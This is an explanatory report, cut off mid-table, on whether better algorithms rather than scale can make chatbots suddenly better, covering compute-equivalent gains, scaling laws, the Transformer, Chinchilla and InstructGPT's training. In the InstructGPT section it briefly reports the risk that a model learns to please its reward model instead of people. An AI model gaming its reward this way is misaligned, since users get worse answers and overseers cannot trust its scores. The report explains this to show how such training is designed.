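# Can an algorithmic advance, rather than scale, make chatbots suddenly better?

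## What counts as a step-change, and how algorithms are told apart from scale

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, at the end of November 2022, followed by GPT-4, a stronger model for the same chatbot, in March 2023. Both felt like leaps to many users. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023, two months after launch.

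Could a better method alone produce another leap like the one in those months, using the same chips, training text and budget? Or did the earlier leaps come from scale, so that the next one will have to as well? The answer depends on what counts as a leap, and on having some way to divide the credit between a method and the computing power behind it.

### How developers make a chatbot

Every chatbot of this kind uses a language model, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training runs the model on real text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next.

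The penalty for each guess is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, and the loss is the average penalty. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four options.

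Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model. It has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model further on good example answers, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on people's preferences; in newer variants, a program checks whether a calculation is correct or code runs. Running the trained model to answer a user's question is called inference.

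The model is only one part of the chatbot people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

Leading companies publish little about how they build their models, so the clearest example comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models released with their data, code and intermediate versions, and reports how long each stage took. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics chips, roughly 47 for the base model and nine for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost $2.75 million, excluding the research that produced the training method.

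The split between pretraining and post-training is even more uneven in tokens than in days. For the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, another 150 billion to finish the base model, and 45 billion of post-training, which is less than 1% of the total. Yet post-training determines what kind of chatbot results. From the same base, Ettinger and colleagues made one model that writes out its reasoning at length before answering and another that answers immediately.

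Developers can improve a chatbot in five ways. They can use more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed in training. They can gather more or better data. They can change the algorithm, which includes the network's architecture, the training method, and the way the model works when it is used. They can allow more inference compute per answer, as reasoning models do when they produce long working. And they can improve the product, for example by offering a simple chat window instead of a programmers' interface, lowering the price, or opening access to everyone.

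Scale here means the amount of compute, parameters and data. An algorithmic advance gets more capability out of the same amounts. The boundaries between categories aren't sharp. Cleaner data is neither more data nor a new algorithm, so some researchers use the wider term "software progress" for every gain at fixed compute. Reasoning models combine two of the five categories, since a training method makes the extra inference compute worth using. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models with more data and compute in initial training, while those since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use.

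### Three meanings of a leap

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what the past trend would predict. The size of the jump is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the usual rate. If a score has risen by 5 points a year and a new release adds 20 at once, that is a four-year jump. The hard parts are choosing the measure and deciding how to extend the old trend, which AI Impacts leaves to judgment.

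People judge leaps in chatbots by at least three measures. Engineers look at efficiency, meaning a lower loss for the same compute or the same loss for less compute. Evaluators look at performance, either scores on standard tests (benchmarks) or the verdicts of people who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Everyone else goes by public reaction, such as when relatives start asking about a chatbot. There can be a leap on one measure with no change in the others.

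ChatGPT is the best-known case of a public reaction far larger than the technical change that preceded it. OpenAI had already been selling access to similar models through an interface for programmers. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that the two were "fundamentally the same technology, maybe with a small difference", the difference being RLHF. But a small technical change can still make a large difference to users.

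In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people compared answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with answers from InstructGPT, the name for versions that had gone through RLHF. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size, to the full GPT-3. So a jump in blind preference can happen without an increase in scale, at least when the starting model hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

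Efficiency can also jump without users getting anything new. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, not counting the compute already used to train BERT, but DistilBERT didn't improve on what BERT could do. A company that saves compute this way may lower its prices or keep the money.

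A benchmark score can also jump while everyday usefulness lags. Systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap." The report attributes this partly to some tests covering only a narrow set of tasks and partly to test questions having leaked into training data.

"Step-change" is best used to mean what the user in the opening question wants, a gain in usefulness that is clearly larger than the earlier trend predicts and arrives with one method or one release. Blind preference tests and good benchmarks come closest to measuring this gain. Public reaction is a poor guide because it also depends on price, access and surprise. Efficiency is further from what users notice, but researchers can use it to separate the effect of a better method from that of a bigger training run.

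### The compute-equivalent gain

New releases usually change several things at once. If a model is better than its predecessor but also took ten times the compute to train, we can't tell from the improvement alone whether its method is better. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed expressing every improvement as the extra training compute that would have produced it. Suppose a model trained by the old method with compute C gets a certain score, and the new method gets a higher score with the same C. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C, where C′ is the estimated compute the old method would have needed to reach the higher score.

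That gives one number for one size of training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced it with a function, f(C), which can vary with the size of the run. It is defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C.

A method with a constant gain of 4 matches the old method's results with a quarter of the compute, whether a student or a large company is training the model. Davidson (2026) illustrates a gain that grows with compute, using invented figures, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. He supposes that mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, has a gain of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of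 six operations per parameter per token. The table shows how much compute each new method would need. The middle row assumes that the growing gain rises by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Old method's compute (FLOP) | New method, constant gain of 4 | New method, growing gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ (gain 1.1) |
| 10²² | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 5.4 × 10²¹ (gain 1.8) |
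| 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (gain 4) |

The two methods are equally good at the bottom of the table, but at the top one is clearly a major improvement and the other is a 10% gain that a busy team might not adopt.

Consider a graph of capability against training compute, where each step along the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase in compute. If the old method traces a straight rising line, the constant gain shifts the whole line left without changing its slope, while the growing gain makes it steeper.

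In symbols, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same distinction with capability equal to k·log F + b, where F is training compute.<br>

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a method that raises b shifts the line, and a method that raises k tilts it. The gain from a shift is e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the rise in b. This gain doesn't depend on F, so it is the same at every size. If the slope instead rises from k₀ to k₁, the old and new lines cross at some amount of compute F*, and the gain is (F/F*)^(1 − k₀/k₁), which grows with F.

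The new line that fits Davidson's invented figures is only about 13% steeper than the old one, and the two lines cross at roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Below that point the gain is less than 1, so a team that tried the idea at 10¹⁹ FLOP would find that it made the model worse, and might drop it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) allows for this case in its category of compute-dependent advances, whose benefit may be small or even negative at the starting level of compute and becomes large only with more compute.

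Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a gain of 4 has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much to match it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on this measure but acknowledges its limitations. A single multiplier cannot show that a method helps more at one scale than at another. It also does not distinguish progress that reduces the compute needed for existing abilities from progress that makes new ones possible.

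### Who gets the credit when the gain grows

If a method's gain is the same at every scale, its contribution is easy to separate from that of scale, because each contributes a factor and the factors multiply. If the gain grows with scale, the two contributions can't be separated this way. Davidson imagines that researchers discover a method when training runs are still fairly small, and that developers then scale up a thousandfold. The measured gain rises to 4, although nobody has improved the method. Both the method and the scaling were necessary for this result, so it is unclear whether to count the increase as algorithmic progress.

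The measured gain from new methods can depend on the compute budget used for the comparison. Suppose, again with Davidson's made-up numbers, that a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, the gain looks like about 3.3. But the company could also run the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5. The second figure answers this report's question because it measures how much the new methods help when nothing else grows.

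*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping unless compute also grows. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Capability equals A times T while T is larger than A, and T² once A reaches T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 20 leaves it at 100 until T increases. Nobody claims that chatbots work quite like this. The paper also gives a reason why past progress could understate what algorithms can do without more compute. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because they expected large runs, and had compute stood still, they might have looked for methods that do more with small ones.

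The choice of the old method matters too. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use mixture of experts, and assume a constant twofold efficiency gain over an otherwise identical ordinary Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. The series shows no progress against that baseline, but the same models' gain rises by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, an older design that falls further behind the Transformer as compute grows. Both figures are correct, so a claimed efficiency gain means little without a stated baseline and size of training run.

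### Loss and usefulness

To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, researchers also need a score on which the two methods tie. They usually use the loss, because it takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, for instance, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 models by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They deliberately left out everything that happens after pretraining. People use chatbots for other tasks, so it matters a lot whether loss tracks performance on those tasks.

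Models with lower loss often do better on other tasks too. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted results on other tasks against loss, and models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, all fell on a single curve. On the hardest tasks, such as school mathematics and programming, small models get almost no answers right, so the paper instead measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct answer. That measure is itself a kind of loss, so some of the agreement is unsurprising. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a match between loss and capability, provided the pretraining data stays the same. This condition limits how widely the match can be used, because better data is one of the main ways to improve a model.

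Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance followed a clean linear trend with loss in only 39% of cases. In the other cases, loss may still be informative, but a straight line can't be used to predict the task score from it.

Sometimes the model with the higher loss even does better on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed in one training setting. The version with a loss of 2.7064 did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after further training than the version with a loss of 2.6088. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes a network design that ended pretraining with a slightly higher loss than the standard design but still beat it on tasks. The gaps in loss are small in both cases, and a large fall in loss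 probably means a better model. But a method that helps users could look slightly worse when judged by loss.

Loss is most misleading for post-training. Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain, mostly as lower bounds. The gain was a factor of more than 3,900 on following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but on many benchmarks there was no gain. The extra training used about 0.31% of the original compute. Depending on the benchmark, RLHF was either one of the largest algorithmic advances on record or no advance. The people who opened ChatGPT in November 2022 saw the gain in instruction following.

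## 2017–2022: the Transformer and the laws of scaling

The network design inside ChatGPT was already more than five years old when the chatbot was released to the public. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, were working on machine translation when they published the design in June 2017 under the name Transformer. Over the next five years, other researchers trained Transformers with thousands of times more compute and worked out how performance improves with size. Then it turned out that their models had been too big for the amount of text used to train them.

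### How an LSTM reads

Before the Transformer, the leading language systems were mostly recurrent neural networks. The best known is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM processes one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size list of numbers as its memory. At each token it computes three sets of values between 0 and 1, called gates. The forget gate multiplies the old memory, so a value near 0 erases an entry and a value near 1 keeps it. The input gate sets how much information from the new token to add, and the output gate sets how much of the memory to use for the next prediction.

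This makes training slow. The network can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499, because the memory left by token 499 is one of its inputs. Graphics chips are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, but the network has to process a text one token at a time, even though the whole text is available during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) identified this sequential processing as the basic constraint on recurrent networks. Developers can train on many texts at once, but with long texts the chips soon run out of memory.

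The other problem is that information fades with distance. If the forget gate for some entry averages 0.95, less than 1% of the original information is left after 100 tokens (0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006). Translation systems were even more constrained. In the simple design that the tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) describes, the network turns the whole source sentence, whether five words or fifty, into one fixed-length list of numbers and writes the translation from that list.

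Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks to fix this, so that the half that produced the translation could draw on individual words of the source. Vaswani and colleagues then removed the recurrent part and kept the attention.

### Attention, step by step

A Transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector. It multiplies that vector by three tables of learned parameters to get three vectors, the token's query, key and value. To update a token, the model compares its query with the keys of the tokens around it. The better a key matches, the more of its token's value goes into the result.

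Suppose a model is updating "it" in the sentence "The cat left the mat because it was hungry". To keep the sums short, the example uses only three earlier words, with four numbers in each query and key and two in each value. The query for "it" is (1, 2, 0, 1). All the numbers here are invented; in a real model they come from training.

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
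|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| mat | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| because | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (2, 2) |

The third column is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Dividing by the square root of the key's length stops the scores from growing just because the lists are long. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their total, 11.11. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

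0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (2, 2) = (6.83, 2.63)

So the new vector for "it" contains mostly information from "cat". If we stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of each key vector.

Within a layer, each token's result can be computed without waiting for any other's, so a chip can process the entire text in a few large matrix multiplications. The distance between words also matters much less, because "cat" is one step away from "it" whether four words or four hundred lie between them.

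The full design runs several attention operations side by side (eight in the standard 2017 model), passes each token through a small ordinary network, and stacks many such layers. Since attention ignores word order, the model adds a signal for each token's position. The translation model had one half for reading and another for writing. GPT models use only the writing half, with a mask that hides later tokens. In training, one pass over a 1,000-token text therefore computes about 1,000 next-token predictions at once. The finished model still writes its answers one token at a time.

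An attention layer takes less arithmetic than a recurrent layer only when the number of tokens, n, is smaller than the length of the vectors, d. The work grows with n²d in an attention layer and with nd² in a recurrent one. In the standard model, d is 512, so a 50-token sentence takes about a tenth as much arithmetic with attention. At 512 tokens the two take the same amount, and beyond that attention takes more.

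### What the translation results showed

Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on two standard translation tasks using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a human translator's. The table gives their figures for the Transformer and some competing models, with training compute in FLOP. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained networks.

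| System | English–German | Compute | English–French | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

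On English–German, Google's LSTM system and the big Transformer took the same compute, and the Transformer scored 3.8 points higher. The base Transformer beat the best earlier ensemble with less than a twentieth of its compute. French was closer. The base model lost to every rival in the table, and the big one won by half a point, although with about a fiftieth of the ensemble's compute. (The paper's abstract and table give 41.8, but its running text gives 41.0, which would put it just behind the ensemble.)

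Vaswani and colleagues estimated training compute by multiplying training time by the number of chips and the speed of each chip. Eight chips running at 9.5 trillion operations per second each for 3.5 days comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. This method includes any time the chips spent waiting, so a design that keeps them busy appears to need less compute even if it does just as much arithmetic. That is reasonable for anyone paying for the chips, but it means that part of the Transformer's advantage probably came from suiting the hardware.

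### Enlarging the model

OpenAI trained the first GPT, a Transformer with 117 million parameters, in 2018. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls it "a direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and data. OpenAI also made small changes to the network, and the text was better than an ordinary web scrape because OpenAI kept only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

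GPT-2 was still trained to predict the next token, but it could do a little summarising, translating and question answering that nobody had trained it to do. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) compared four sizes of the model on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Accuracy rose from 46% with 117 million parameters to 55%, 60% and finally 63% with 1.5 billion. GPT-2 was still far from dependable. OpenAI reported that it took a few tries to get a good sample and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

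In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University turned this pattern into a formula. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss follows a power law in training compute:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here C is the compute used in a well-run training run, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the data and the tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A loss of 3 would fall to about 2.67, and the perplexity would fall from 20 to 14.5. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute.

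So progress through scale is steady but very expensive. The formula can't hold forever, because no model can predict text perfectly and the loss must level off above zero. Later versions add a constant for this minimum loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical treatment of deep learning, advises treating any such law as a local description of the data, since the slope can differ between sets of experiments.

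Kaplan and colleagues also found that changing the Transformer's shape while keeping its size fixed hardly affected the loss. A network with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. The choice between a Transformer and an LSTM mattered more. Trained on the same text, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers with the same number of parameters, but did worse on later tokens, where there is more earlier text to use. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues measured the gap between the two designs in terms of compute.

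With GPT-3, OpenAI bet that the power law would continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) describes a model with GPT-2's design, except that some attention layers are limited to nearby tokens. The model has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss stayed close to the power law over another hundredfold increase in compute.

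Some abilities grew much faster than the loss fell. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of the model and gave them arithmetic problems, with a few solved examples in the prompt. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time. The largest got 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition. It probably hadn't memorised the answers, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems. In another test, about 80 people per model tried to tell short machine-written news articles from human ones. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with the largest, barely better than guessing.

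GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion among researchers, notes that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

In 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to programmers through an API. Developers built products on it and journalists wrote about it, but the public reaction was far smaller than the later reaction to ChatGPT. Because GPT-3 was a base model, people who wanted a useful answer often had to write the start of a document that the answer would naturally continue, or give several worked examples first.

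### The Chinchilla correction

Training compute grows with both parameters and tokens, so a developer with more compute can train a bigger model or use more text. Kaplan and colleagues had also concluded that most of the extra compute should go into a bigger model, because larger models learn more from each token. By their exponents, a developer with a hundred times the compute should make the model about 29 times bigger and the training text only 3.5 times longer.

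Other developers did much the same. By early 2022, GPT-3, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher from Google's DeepMind, and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG had each been trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

A team at DeepMind then repeated the exercise with more than 400 training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss as a sum:

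L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite network, and B/D^β is the loss added by having limited text. If a developer enlarges only the model, B/D^β does not change. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways, and each time found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. A developer with a hundred times the compute should therefore train a model ten times bigger on ten times as much text.

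The earlier work went wrong partly because of its training schedule. During training, developers gradually shrink the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and the results are best when this schedule ends with the training run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models and read off losses partway through, which made the amount of text seem less important than it is. Most of their models were also very small.

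The 2020 paper's own equations for compute and for data contradicted each other at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues thought that point was still many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher's training run nearly reached it, at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.

To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better in 51 of them. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4% in June 2023, a mark Chinchilla passed 15 months early. Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter as much computation as Gopher to produce each answer.

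Chinchilla is about as clear a case as there is of a better method producing a better large model with no extra compute. But some of the improvement may have come from its slightly better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), modified tokeniser and somewhat different mix of text, and there were only two large runs to compare. The method also needed more than four times as much text, so a developer who had run out of good text couldn't have used it in the same way.

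On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, which makes Chinchilla's loss about 4% lower. By Kaplan's exponent, achieving the same reduction without the new balance would take a little over twice the compute. This estimate is rough and may be too high, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which is more likely to have included the test articles. But a roughly twofold gain is tiny compared with the growth in compute from the big Transformer of 2017 to Gopher, which was about 25,000-fold.

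Developers have since gone well beyond Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The smaller Olmo 3 model was pretrained on more than 800. Hoffmann and colleagues sought the best model for a given training budget. But a company that expects millions of users also pays for every answer, so extra training on a small model can be cheaper in the long run.

### The Bitter Lesson and its limits

A month after the GPT-2 announcement, the computer scientist Richard Sutton published the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that for seventy years researchers had made the same mistake of building human knowledge into their programs, such as chess strategy or theories of how people produce speech. This helped for a while, but then programs with much less built-in knowledge overtook theirs by using more computing power for search and learning, a bitter result for people who would like their own insight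 to matter more.

GPT-3 seems to strongly support Sutton. Nobody programmed it to add or translate, and those abilities appeared as the models got bigger. If he's right, a much better chatbot will probably come from bigger computers.

But someone also has to discover the general methods that win. An LSTM is a general learning method, with no grammar or facts built in, and it was available twenty years before the Transformer. Google's translation results show how well each design performed with the same compute. Sutton's essay doesn't really contradict this, since he was criticising hand-built knowledge, not new algorithms. It is more useful as advice to look for algorithms that keep improving as compute grows.

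The strength of the reply depends on whether the Transformer was hard to replace. Convolutional networks also process a whole text in parallel, and on English–German translation one scored about two points below the base Transformer while using three times the compute. Without the Transformer, someone might have scaled up a convolutional network and got most of the way to GPT-3. Or the network might have stalled, as LSTMs did on long passages. It's hard to say, because no one has published a training run of a convolutional network the size of GPT-3.

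The record shows a long delay between the Transformer and its effect on the public. It was probably the largest algorithmic advance of the period, but in 2017 it improved translation scores by only a few BLEU points. Nearly three years later, GPT-3 used roughly 14,000 times the compute of the big translation model, and its abilities surprised even specialists. The general public became interested more than two years after that, following the instruction training that OpenAI first tried in InstructGPT. An equally large advance could already have been published as a modest improvement on a narrow test.

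## 2022: how instruction training and a chat window produced ChatGPT

GPT-3 could do more than most people got it to do. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story ideas instead of the story. That's a sensible continuation for a base model, since writing prompts on the web often appear in lists.

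In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. At the end of November it released ChatGPT, which combined similar training with a newer base model and a free web page open to anyone. Only ChatGPT caught the public's attention. If the training explains that reaction, an improved training method can make chatbots suddenly better with hardly any extra compute. But the reaction might also be due to the web page, which needed almost no compute, or to the base model, which took a great deal of compute to train.

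### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Long Ouyang and 19 colleagues at OpenAI describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and collected realistic requests for the model to practise on. At first the contractors had to make these up, because people rarely typed plain instructions into GPT-3. Later most requests came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT on a test page.

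The contractors wrote good answers to some of these prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict the answers token by token, just as in pretraining. This set had about 13,000 prompts, and the model went through it 16 times. Measured by its loss on examples it hadn't seen, the model was overfitting after the first pass. But people liked its answers more after further passes, so loss was again a poor guide to what users wanted.

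Next, the contractors ranked answers instead of writing them. The researchers showed them between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. They gave it 6 billion parameters because a version with 175 billion would have taken far more compute and was sometimes unstable during training.

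For one pair of answers, the reward model's loss is

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r₁ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred and r₂ is the score of the other. The function σ turns the difference r₁ − r₂ into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, the same penalty a language model gets for each token.

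Suppose the prompt is "What happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin?" One answer is that the pumpkin bursts. The other, which GPT-3 actually gave, is that the pumpkin pulls the cannonball in because pumpkins are strong magnets. The contractor prefers the first answer, but the untrained reward model scores it 0.5 and the second 1.5 (both scores are invented). The difference is −1, the probability is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the first answer's score and lowers the second's. If the scores are eventually reversed, the difference is +1, the probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The push on the scores is proportional to one minus the probability, so it shrinks from 0.73 to 0.27 as the scores come to match the contractor's preference.

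This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change the result, so the researchers shifted the scale until the answers the contractors wrote averaged zero.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers a new prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The 31,000 prompts for this step needed no human labels because the reward model does the scoring.

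The risk is that the model learns to please the reward model and not people. The reward model has seen only a limited number of rankings, and there may be odd pieces of text that it scores highly and everyone else dislikes. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned from the written answers:

reward − β · ln(p_new / p_old)

In this expression, p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer, p_old is the probability that the starting model gives to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2, again an invented number, an answer with a reward of 2.0 that has become 10 times as likely loses 0.46 and keeps 1.54. A more unusual answer with a reward of 2.5 that has become 10,000 times as likely loses 1.84 and keeps 0.66. The ordinary answer scores higher after the penalty, even though the reward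 model gave the unusual one a higher reward.

The penalty doesn't correct the raters' biases. OpenAI (2022) admitted in its launch post for ChatGPT that the chatbot was often too wordy, and blamed this partly on trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

Training for human approval also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers called this an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The final InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, though people greatly preferred its answers.

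### What people preferred, and how much compute it took

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, all with GPT-3's architecture. To test the models, they had contractors judge answers to prompts from customers whose requests hadn't appeared in training. The contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, even when the researchers gave GPT-3 worked examples before the request.

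Those examples came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. With both models at 175 billion parameters, the winning text cut InstructGPT's win rate over GPT-3 from about 85% to 71%. Under the reward model's formula, those win rates correspond to score leads of 1.73 over plain GPT-3 and 0.90 over GPT-3 with the prompt. By this rough calculation, a good prompt closed about half the gap without any training.

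Each stage of training also helped. The model trained only on written examples gave better answers than GPT-3 did, even when GPT-3 was given a prompt to help it follow instructions, and reinforcement learning improved the answers further.

The researchers also hired raters who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors who had, which suggests that the model had not just learned those contractors' tastes. The pattern was also much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 as on those written for InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the raters were all paid contractors judging other people's requests, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the percentages are a fairly rough measure of what customers would have chosen.

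InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, 21% of the time compared with 41%. It still handled false premises badly. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, although it added that no scientific evidence supported them.

The compute figures are in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations in total.

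| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's pretraining | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Learning from written answers | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning, with pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6% |

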